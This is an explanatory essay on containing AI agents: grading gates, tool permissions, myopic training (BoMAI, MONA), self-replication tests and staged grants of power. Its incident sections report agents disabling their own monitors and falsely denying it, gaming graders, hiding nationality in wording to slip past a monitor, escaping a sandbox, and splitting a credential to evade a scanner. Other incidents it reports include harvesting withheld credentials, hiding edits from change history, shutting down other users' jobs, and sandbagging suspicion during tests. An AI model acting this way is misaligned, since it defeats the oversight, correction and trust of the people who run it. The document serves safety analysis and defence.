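The system has a fixed kernel and an editable "genome". The genome contains the prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons and the procedure of the "meta agent" that proposes changes. The kernel contains the scoring programs, the archive, the spending limits and the gate that every change to the genome must pass. Ganesan's rule is that the genome should contain anything the agent may have a legitimate reason to change, but nothing that would let it change its own grade. The kernel also records tool calls, so the record does not depend on an agent's account of what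 it ran. Doing the same in the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept the markers out of the agents' reach.

Agents see only a public score. If a task has hidden data, the kernel also computes a private score, which determines what counts as a result. Some tasks have no hidden data because a program can check the answer exactly. For those, the kernel reruns the same check in its own sandbox.

#### The gate

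The gate rejects a proposed edit if it changes even one byte of a protected file or changes more than 12 files in total. The kernel then compares the edited system with the current one on two sets of tasks. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, may not fall by more than 0.03 on either set, and the cost may not exceed 1.5 times the current cost. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review.

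The rule holds back large improvements because a sudden jump can mean that an agent has found a flaw in the grader. The agent that removed the markers reached a perfect score after two modifications. The rule is much weaker against gradual changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench over many steps, and a gate that checks one step at a time might never have stopped it. Small losses can also accumulate, as Wei and colleagues point out for any system that accepts revisions repeatedly. Ten edits that each lower the score by 0.029 would lower it by 0.29 in total, though none would exceed the 0.03 limit.

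The gate has evaluated only one edit that the system derived for itself, which added four lessons to the playbook. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the cost was 2.02 times as high, so the gate rejected the edit. All the discoveries therefore came from the original genome, and Ganesan acknowledges that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. The test provides little evidence of how well the gate would stop a harmful edit.

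It also shows how much evidence a small gain needs. Wei and colleagues give a rule for deciding when a measured gain is reliable. If a developer compares at most K candidates in each of T rounds, on m fresh tasks each time, the measured gain has to exceed

√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m),

where δ is the accepted chance of ever approving a change that is not a real improvement. For one candidate, one round and δ = 5%, a gain of 0.017 would need about 20,700 fresh tasks, while a gain of 0.3 would need only 67. (The rule is cautious, so fewer might be enough in practice.) But even a statistically certain gain is only a gain by the grader's measure. That is why it makes sense for a person to look at the largest gains, although they are the easiest to confirm statistically.

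#### Flaws in the graders

Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round. These programs graded the research problems, so the incidents did not involve the gate for self-edits, but they show how hard it is to write a reliable grader.

An agent asked to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers appeared to reduce it to one parameter in 2.5 minutes. It did this by writing four of the network's weights into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count, though a strict count gave five parameters. An agent searching for planets that pass in front of their stars realised that the scorer set no limit on the credit for signals seen only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them.

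In both cases, the agents had described the loophole in their reports. Ganesan concludes that reading their notebooks is an easy way to detect gaming. It is, but it depends on the agents being candid.

A different kind of flaw appeared when an agent wrote the grader for a task to find a sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order) with fewer than 180 comparisons. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a record-breaking network with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364, below the 0.455 for the existing record. A validation step, an adversarial audit and an independent check all missed the error. Nobody was gaming the grader, and no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. But preventing agents from changing a grader doesn't ensure that it is correct, and it also prevents them from fixing its mistakes.

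Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the records systematically for such attempts.

### New tools without new authority

Agents that edit their scaffolds often do so by writing tools, which can save a lot of work. Wei and colleagues report a demonstration in which OpenAI's Codex wrote itself tools for looking up and summarising spreadsheet data. Tool calls in the first task fell from 13 to 3. Writing the tools made that task slower, but after five similar tasks Codex had used about 110,000 fewer tokens in total than it would have without them.

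Their rule for such cases is that an agent must not gain permissions by creating a new capability. Suppose a company's agent may read invoices but not pay them. It can still write a program that makes bank transfers, since the program is only text, but the program must not be able to move money when the agent runs it. The bank connection should therefore check the agent's permissions whichever tool sends the request, and a new tool should start with no permissions of its own.

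The rule is easy to break by accident. If the company installs the new tool on a server that already holds its bank password, the agent gains the server's authority through the tool. Testing the tool does not prevent this, because a working payment program will pass. In the Infinity Machine, an agent can request a tool, a second agent writes it along with some tests, and the kernel reruns the tests before anyone may use it. The tests check that the tool works, while the sandbox, where the network is off by default, keeps it from acting on the outside world.

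Tools that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. An agent with one tool that reads customer records and another that updates a public status page can publish those records. Wei and colleagues recommend minimal permissions that expire after a set time, but they describe two problems as open: checking how combined tools behave, and withdrawing permissions when the parts a tool relies on change.

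### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two cases that OpenAI disclosed on October 20, 2026, show that an agent can remove a safeguard without being part of any self-improvement project. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts on October 3 while repairing a testing system. Its instructions prohibited it from sending messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not done so. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

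Both agents were doing internal coding work. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes the tasks as routine, and *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agents weakened the monitoring while carrying out their tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, by contrast, were taking a hacking test.

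OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation and has not determined whether the agents followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Two cases are too few to settle the question. In the first case, the agent may have read an instruction too literally. If the alerts went out through the chat app, switching them off was one way to avoid sending messages. The second case is harder to excuse because the agent's denial was false, though it may have misreported its work without intending to deceive.

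Developers can fix the boundary without first settling whether the agent misread an instruction or intended to evade the monitor. In both cases, the agent's ordinary permission to edit code extended to the software that monitored it. If the monitor had run under a separate account that the agent could not modify, neither would have been enough to switch it off. The monitor should also start automatically with every program an agent launches, so that the agent cannot leave it out. Developers should check the monitor's own records to confirm that it is running, since an agent's assurance may be false.

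## Denying persistence beyond the task

When an agent weakens its monitor or edits its own notes, much of the harm comes later, because the change is still there when the next run starts. Even a system that stops on schedule can leave many such changes in place.

| What persists | Usual denial | How the denial can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory kept between episodes | Reset to a saved state | The agent left notes somewhere the reset does not cover |
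| Processes and credentials that outlive the task | Expiry | A job keeps running on another machine, or a password lasts too long |
| Copies of the model elsewhere | Protection of the weights | The weights leak, or were public already |
| Goals that reach past the episode | Rewards confined to the episode | The model acquires such goals in some other way |

Resetting an agent's sandbox erases what the agent wrote there, but not what it wrote elsewhere. Before the Hugging Face breach, agents exchanged messages through a shared package service, and resetting their sandboxes would not have removed those messages.

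Expiry deals with things that keep working after the agent has stopped. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a backup failed, and gives it a password that is valid for a year. The agent sets up a nightly job that retries the backup, reports success and stops. The job will run until somebody notices it, and anyone who finds the password in a log can use it for months. A password valid for an hour would have limited that misuse. Shutting down the agent's machine would have ended the job only if the job ran on that machine.

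Resets and expiry dates don't affect a copy on somebody else's computer, so the developer has to prevent the weights from leaving. Even then, the agent could leave instructions for a different model.

Keeping a system from having goals that outlast its task is harder. Nobody can find such a goal in the weights and delete it, so researchers have looked for ways to train systems that get no reward for pursuing longer-term goals.

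### Rewards that end with the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops this idea for a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses a button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. The episode also has a time limit.

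In an episode with steps numbered 0 to m − 1, BoMAI at step j chooses its actions to maximise

V = E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁],

the expected reward for the rest of that episode. It calculates the expectation from whichever model of the world it considers most probable. Rewards from later episodes do not appear in the sum.

Even if BoMAI persuaded the operator to seize a power station for it, the operator could not do so until the door opened, and by then the episode's rewards would be final. The plan therefore adds nothing to V, however clever BoMAI is. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. BoMAI may still have an incentive to gain power inside the room, for example over the operator's opinion of its answers. It also has an incentive to keep the operator from leaving early, because it would then lose the remaining rewards.

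BoMAI remembers all its earlier episodes and uses them to improve its model of the world, so it combines a long memory with a short-term goal. A developer can limit a system's memory and the time span of its goals separately.

#### What the proof assumes

The argument works only if BoMAI believes it, and BoMAI has to learn how the world works. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, even if someone alters the memory later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit past observations equally well. Under the second, BoMAI would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging tampering after leaving the room.

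Cohen and colleagues deal with this by having BoMAI assign lower prior weight to world models that use more memory during an episode. The weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses during the episode and β is between 0 and 1. Memory used between episodes does not lower the weight. A model that tracks only the room can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A model in which outside events determine the reward has to simulate those events during the episode, which should take more cells. With β = 1/2, ten extra cells divide a model's prior weight by 1,024.

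The safety proof then rests on these assumptions:

- The true environment is among the world models that BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which BoMAI could gain by influencing the outside world needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on models in which outside influence gains it nothing. A separate proof shows that BoMAI learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over some episodes to teach it. This proof also assumes that the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities BoMAI considers.

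The theorem holds only "eventually," which is a serious limitation because it covers no particular early episode. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough to plan anything outside, but they offer only an informal argument for this. The assumption about memory is also hard to check. Their evidence, that the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, is only loosely related to it. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

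BoMAI's sealed room matters as much as its objective. An agent with a live internet connection can affect the outside world during an episode, and those effects can change its reward before the episode ends. Limiting rewards to the episode removes only the agent's incentive to make plans that succeed after the episode ends. A developer who wants the full benefit of BoMAI's objective also has to prevent the agent from acting on the outside world during the episode.

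### Training one step at a time

BoMAI can still plan across a whole episode. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, shortens the horizon to a single step. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to counter reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action at step t that maximises

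rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces this with

rₜ + aₜ,

where aₜ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model. The trained model can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer could see beforehand why they would help.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were thorough, and it counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1, and the code then earns 1.0 against easy tests or 0.6 against thorough ones (the figures for the code are made up). Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.1 with easy tests and 0.7 with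 thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on only the reward for the tests, which is 0.1 either way, so it doesn't favor easy tests.

The models did behave this way. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. It earned a higher measured reward than with MONA, but its code did worse on thorough tests the researchers had held back.

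The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the training data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality 100% of the time and the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

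Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the model wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. The monitor did not detect this, and penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

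In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could earn a second reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the rates for ordinary training and ideal approval from the team's released data, then ran a small pilot in which simple learned classifiers replaced the ideal overseer.

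| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row provides very little evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations once. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or it might bring the cheating back.

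#### What MONA costs and leaves out

Measured by total reward, a MONA-trained model will almost always do worse than one trained to maximise that total. The important loss is strategies that work but that no overseer would have approved in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players until they saw how well it worked. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move. But MONA does not limit a model to copying people. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the best MONA policy earns at least as much reward as the expert.

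The approval must not depend on what actually happened next. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text, the agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. This restriction is awkward for developers because real outcomes are usually their cheapest and most accurate feedback.

MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the answers the tests expect. It removes one incentive for long-term scheming but doesn't rule it out, because a model might have long-term goals from earlier training or from a "character" that its developers tried to give it.

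In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because they could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. That advice looks weaker after the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI was slow to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues also wrote that once models look capable of self-replication, developers should assume that they will fail to detect or fix some reward hacking.

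### Whether models can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an earlier measurement of that capability. The institute, a government body, built 20 tests called RepliBench and reported results on 11 of them. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it and keeping the model running. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

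A model that scores 60% on separate tasks may be much less likely to complete the whole sequence. If it managed each of four stages 60% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

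The newest results are from Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which reported on October 12 that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

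Small models matter here because they can run on cheap household devices, where there is no data centre to switch off. Zhou and Freeman expect copies of these models to spread slowly, taking days to double in number. That is still fast enough to be a problem, because copies that doubled every three days would grow from one to about a thousand in a month.

These tests were easier than self-replication would be under real conditions. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments do not show self-replication. This is a reasonable objection about what the experiments demonstrated, but it is less reassuring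 about the future, because better small models could direct the process from the device itself.

The ability to replicate is also only part of the risk. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes tests of more than 20 agents under realistic operating pressures. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated successfully in every test of ability, but they differed dramatically in how they used it. The UK institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Raizada and Chavarria's *SOCK* benchmark (2025) grades the ability to make a working copy separately from the ability to keep copies going. The models tested had trouble retaining context, which made lasting replication harder.

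Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed gave conflicting evidence. Their review covers models up to mid-2025, so it does not count against Anthropic's later result. They also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a model onto the open internet to see whether it spreads.

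The developer of an unreleased model has reason to keep the weights where the model cannot access them, largely regardless of who is right about the tests. The model cannot copy itself elsewhere without its weights, and the developer cannot recall a copy once it has spread. This protection is no longer available for a model whose weights are already public.

### When an episode lasts for days

Resetting a system after every episode limits it much less when an episode lasts two weeks. In spring 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to an internal model it had designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The same model had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes what went wrong.

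In one case, staff asked the model to work on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat system, but the competition's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked the GitHub submission, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its work.

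OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one by another company's AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was slight, and the competition arguably benefited. But the case shows that a reset can undo little once something has left the sandbox. Although OpenAI could end the model's session, the idea still spread.

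In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces, had its program reassemble them, and stated openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues had imagined a similar case in which an agent learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner misses it. OpenAI does not say whether its model learned this kind of evasion in training.

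Checking each action separately was inadequate here because each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's models also became worse at remembering their instructions as a run got longer.

#### Withdrawing and restoring access

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI then restored limited access.

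Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no counts or percentages. A replayed run also might not repeat the original misbehaviour, because models behave somewhat randomly and OpenAI could not rebuild every situation exactly. Since OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, the replay is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

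The label "low-severity" also deserves some scrutiny. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Both outcomes were mild, the second only by luck, and a safeguard that misses such a command may miss it again when the command succeeds.

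OpenAI reported no serious circumvention during staff use of the model in the several weeks since it had restored access. This was weaker evidence than it might have seemed, because OpenAI's monitoring was failing to detect the Hugging Face breach during some of those weeks.

### What forgetting costs

Persistence is a large part of what people want from an agent. The model that spent an hour getting out of its sandbox could also work on a mathematical problem long enough to solve it, and OpenAI attributes both its usefulness and its extra opportunities for harm to this persistence. Capping runs at an hour would have reduced the danger but probably also prevented the mathematical discovery.

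Memory between tasks is valuable for more ordinary reasons. If an agent needs 15 minutes to learn its way around a project and does 20 tasks a week, resetting it before each task wastes five hours a week. Forgetting can also make a system less safe, because an agent that no longer remembers being told to post only on Slack is more likely to post elsewhere. OpenAI trained its model to remember more for this reason.

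These restrictions therefore differ a lot in how much they reduce a system's usefulness. Short-lived passwords and well-guarded weights barely affect users, and developers have no good reason to omit them for an experimental system. Resetting memory reduces usefulness more, although a developer can recover some of the loss by letting the agent pass on a short written summary that a person reads before the next run. Limits on run length, or on how far ahead training rewards a model for planning, reduce usefulness the most because they prevent some of the results that developers built the system to get.

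## How a denied power is granted in stages

Denying a power makes a system less useful, so developers eventually want to grant some of the powers they have withheld. In an extension review, people decide whether to grant a particular system a particular power. Each grant should be small enough to test and easy to take back. The steps below combine practices from other safety-critical fields with ones AI developers have tried, and an invented example illustrates them.

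A drug company's agent answers questions from a stored collection of scientific papers and has no network connection. Users complain that it misses recent work, so the team that runs it requests read access to the live web.

### The steps of a review

The request should name one power and one purpose. "Internet access" covers several powers, including posting and logging in. A better request would be to let the agent open public pages on the websites of 40 named journals to find papers published since the collection was last updated. Naming the purpose lets reviewers look for a way to achieve it without the power. For example, an ordinary program could download new papers every night and add them to the collection. If that meets the users' needs, the review can end there. Suppose it doesn't, because the agent often needs a correction or data file that a paper links to, and nobody can predict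 which one.

The next stage is a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the new power could cause harm, including in combination with powers the agent already has. The company's agent can read unpublished drafts by the company's scientists, but without a connection it cannot send them to anyone outside. If it had a connection, a hostile page could trick it into leaking a sentence from a draft by requesting a web address that contains the sentence.

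| Hazard | Limit attached to the grant | Test before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Private text leaks through a page address | The agent picks from links that a separate program has collected, and cannot write addresses itself | Plant marked phrases in the drafts and search every outgoing request for them |
| Hostile text misleads the agent | Nobody stores drafts on the machine that has live access | Mix hostile pages into a simulated journal site |
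| A request changes something on a site | The agent has no accounts, and the program drops links that confirm or cancel anything | Use a simulated site that records every change |
| The agent overloads a site | One page every two seconds, and 500 a day | Set a task that seems to need thousands of pages |

The limits overlap on purpose. The link program reduces leaks but doesn't end them, because picking one of 1,024 links still conveys 10 bits. Moving the drafts elsewhere leaves much less to leak. Engineers should also attack the limits directly, for example by sending forbidden requests to the link program by hand. If they test only the agent, a clean result could mean that the limit works or that the agent never tried to cross it.

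The team then writes a safety case. Lee and colleagues break one down into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the agent cannot send text from a draft to an outside website. The argument is that the drafts are on another machine and the agent cannot write its own addresses, and the evidence is the machine's configuration and the results of the attacks. Lee and colleagues point out that a conventional safety case, such as one for a railway, largely holds until the next design change. An AI application, however, may depend on a model that another company updates without notice. The drug company should therefore specify the model version in the safety case and let the permission lapse if that version changes.

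People who do not gain from approval should make the decision. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's launch date is a poor choice, even if honest. But reviewers who gain nothing from approval and take the blame for accidents have a reason to refuse everything. Written reasons help with both problems because they let others examine a careless approval and let the team answer a refusal with new evidence. Reviewers can also grant less than the team requested, such as five journals instead of 40.

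An approved power starts with a limited trial. Ten scientists might use the live agent for a month while someone reads the request log each day. The team should decide beforehand what would stop the trial, such as a single marked phrase in an outgoing request, because they may be tempted to explain away a bad result once users like the new feature.

When the trial ends, the permission should expire unless reviewers renew it. If it continued by default, someone would have to argue for withdrawing it, probably against every team that had come to depend on it. Keeping the old stored collection up to date makes withdrawal easier, because the scientists can go back to using it the same day.

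### How much evidence clean tests give

Suppose the agent goes through n tests and never leaks private text. If the true chance of a leak is p in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of getting n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small values of p, n is roughly 3/p.

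| Failure rate to rule out | Independent clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

About 3,000 tests without a leak therefore bound the leak rate at 1 in 1,000. That may not be good enough, because an agent that answers 200 questions a day could still leak something every five days on average.

The calculation assumes that the team planned one run of tests and reported it. If the agent leaks, the team might make a change that does nothing and start again from zero. An agent that leaks on average once in 1,000 tests has a 5% chance of passing each new run of 2,995. Over ten runs, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reviewers therefore need to see all the runs, including the failures.

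It is also hard to make the tests independent. If the team builds 30 hostile pages and shows each to the agent 100 times, it has 3,000 results but has learned about only 30 pages. In the worst case, the agent always reacts the same way to a given page, so the results amount to 30 tests, and 30 clean tests only bound the failure rate at about 9.5%.

The inference is weaker still if the model recognises tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview estimates, from the model's internal activity, that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Considering the possibility need not change what a model does. But if a model always behaved well when it suspected a test, and suspected 29% of tests at random, only 71% of the results would be informative, and the team would need about 4,200 tests instead of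 3,000. If it instead recognised every test that offered it a chance to misbehave, no number of clean results would show how it behaves when it believes the opportunity is real.

Conditions can also change after the tests. The 95% figure applies to the mix of pages the team tested, and on the live web someone may write a kind of hostile page the team did not imagine. If one works, others can copy it, and the failure rate could rise from almost 0% to almost 100% within a day. The team can rely less on test counts by using limits that engineers can inspect. For example, moving the drafts to a machine the agent cannot reach protects them even from kinds of hostile pages that nobody has invented yet.

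### The recombinant-DNA precedent

In the 1970s, biologists held something like an extension review for their whole field. They had learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared creating a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk.

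The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and banned a few kinds of experiment. They also introduced biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For one grade of weakened bacterium, the added DNA could survive in no more than one cell in 100 million under conditions that imitated nature. Each institution set up a committee to check its laboratories.

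NIH relaxed the limits as evidence came in. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH eased the rules in 1978 and again over the next few years. To test the risk directly, researchers in a maximum-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s, most routine experiments needed only basic precautions.

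Two features of this history transfer well to AI. Researchers received permission for classes of experiment at stated levels of containment, instead of a single verdict on whether the technology was safe. Researchers who wanted the rules loosened also had a reason to run experiments that could justify loosening them.

The analogy fails mainly because bacteria do not look for a way out. A sealed laboratory that holds one strain will probably hold a similar one, whereas a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. NIH could also rely for years on what it had learned about one strain, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and evidence about an old model may not apply to its successor. Weakening a model also removes much of what its developer built it for, while weakened bacteria still copied DNA well enough to be useful.

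Biologists could also test their main fear by experimenting on mice in a sealed room. No comparable experiment can test the fear that a model would seize an opportunity that exists only in the real world. Enforcement differed too. The NIH guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily. No single funder can bind the leading AI developers in this way.

Even in biology, people worried about self-review, because scientists who wanted to do the experiments had largely written the rules and each local committee consisted mostly of the institution's staff. The 1978 revision of the rules required at least a fifth of a committee's members to have no other connection with the institution.

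### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that an outside body review AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a design choice separate from ability. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

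| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user calls on it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Never asks; the user can only watch or switch it off |

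An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but argues that the agent will not exceed a certain level. The outside body runs its own private tests, then issues the certificate or asks for changes. If a new tool or environment invalidates the certificate, the developer has to apply again, though the body can deal with minor changes faster. The drug company's agent would need a new certificate before it went online, even if its users supervised it exactly as before.

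A certificate would be a useful part of an extension review but could not replace one, because how often an agent asks for help is different from how much damage it can do. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that runs unsupervised in the background but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and little power. They also observe that an agent that earns money on its own poses similar risks to one that first needs a single click of approval. Users who approve requests all day may stop reading them, and they worry that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more freedom.

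The proposed test also has a gap. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then allow slightly more help each round until its success rate passes a threshold. This measures the least help the agent needs, but a certificate has to establish the most freedom the agent will take. An agent that needs advice to do a task well may still attempt it without advice and do it badly. To enforce a firm upper limit, the scaffold would have to stop the agent until the user replied.

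### Anthropic's 24-hour assessment

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Because Claude Mythos Preview's abilities had increased so much during training, the company first kept it out of agentic internal tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for 24 hours and let only a small group test it. This was meant to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems.

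Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real internal coding requests and looked for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities. They also tested a version of the model after suppressing its awareness of being tested. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

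The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told a user about malicious instructions instead of following them. But it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes falsely reported completing steps, or submitted proofs it knew to be wrong. Wider internal use began on February 24, 2026.

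Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. It searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In one case it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. In a later behavioural test, a simulated user told it to escape a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

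Anthropic is fairly confident that these were reckless attempts to finish tasks and that the model had no hidden goal. It acknowledges that testing in the 24-hour window missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. The automated auditor struggled to imitate very long sessions, and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work across a company. The deadline also encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures. Anthropic now plans to rehearse the tests on earlier versions and run more of them inside its real tools.

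The difficulty of catching rare behaviour in tests supports this explanation. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, testers would need to read about 3 million randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Targeted tests can make a rare behaviour more common, but only if someone has thought of the situation that provokes it.

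That makes the limited trial the most important step for this kind of failure. An extension review would have added a stage between the small testing group and widespread use, perhaps one department working for a few weeks without access to shared evaluation servers. Monitoring could then have found the same recklessness while the model could do less damage.

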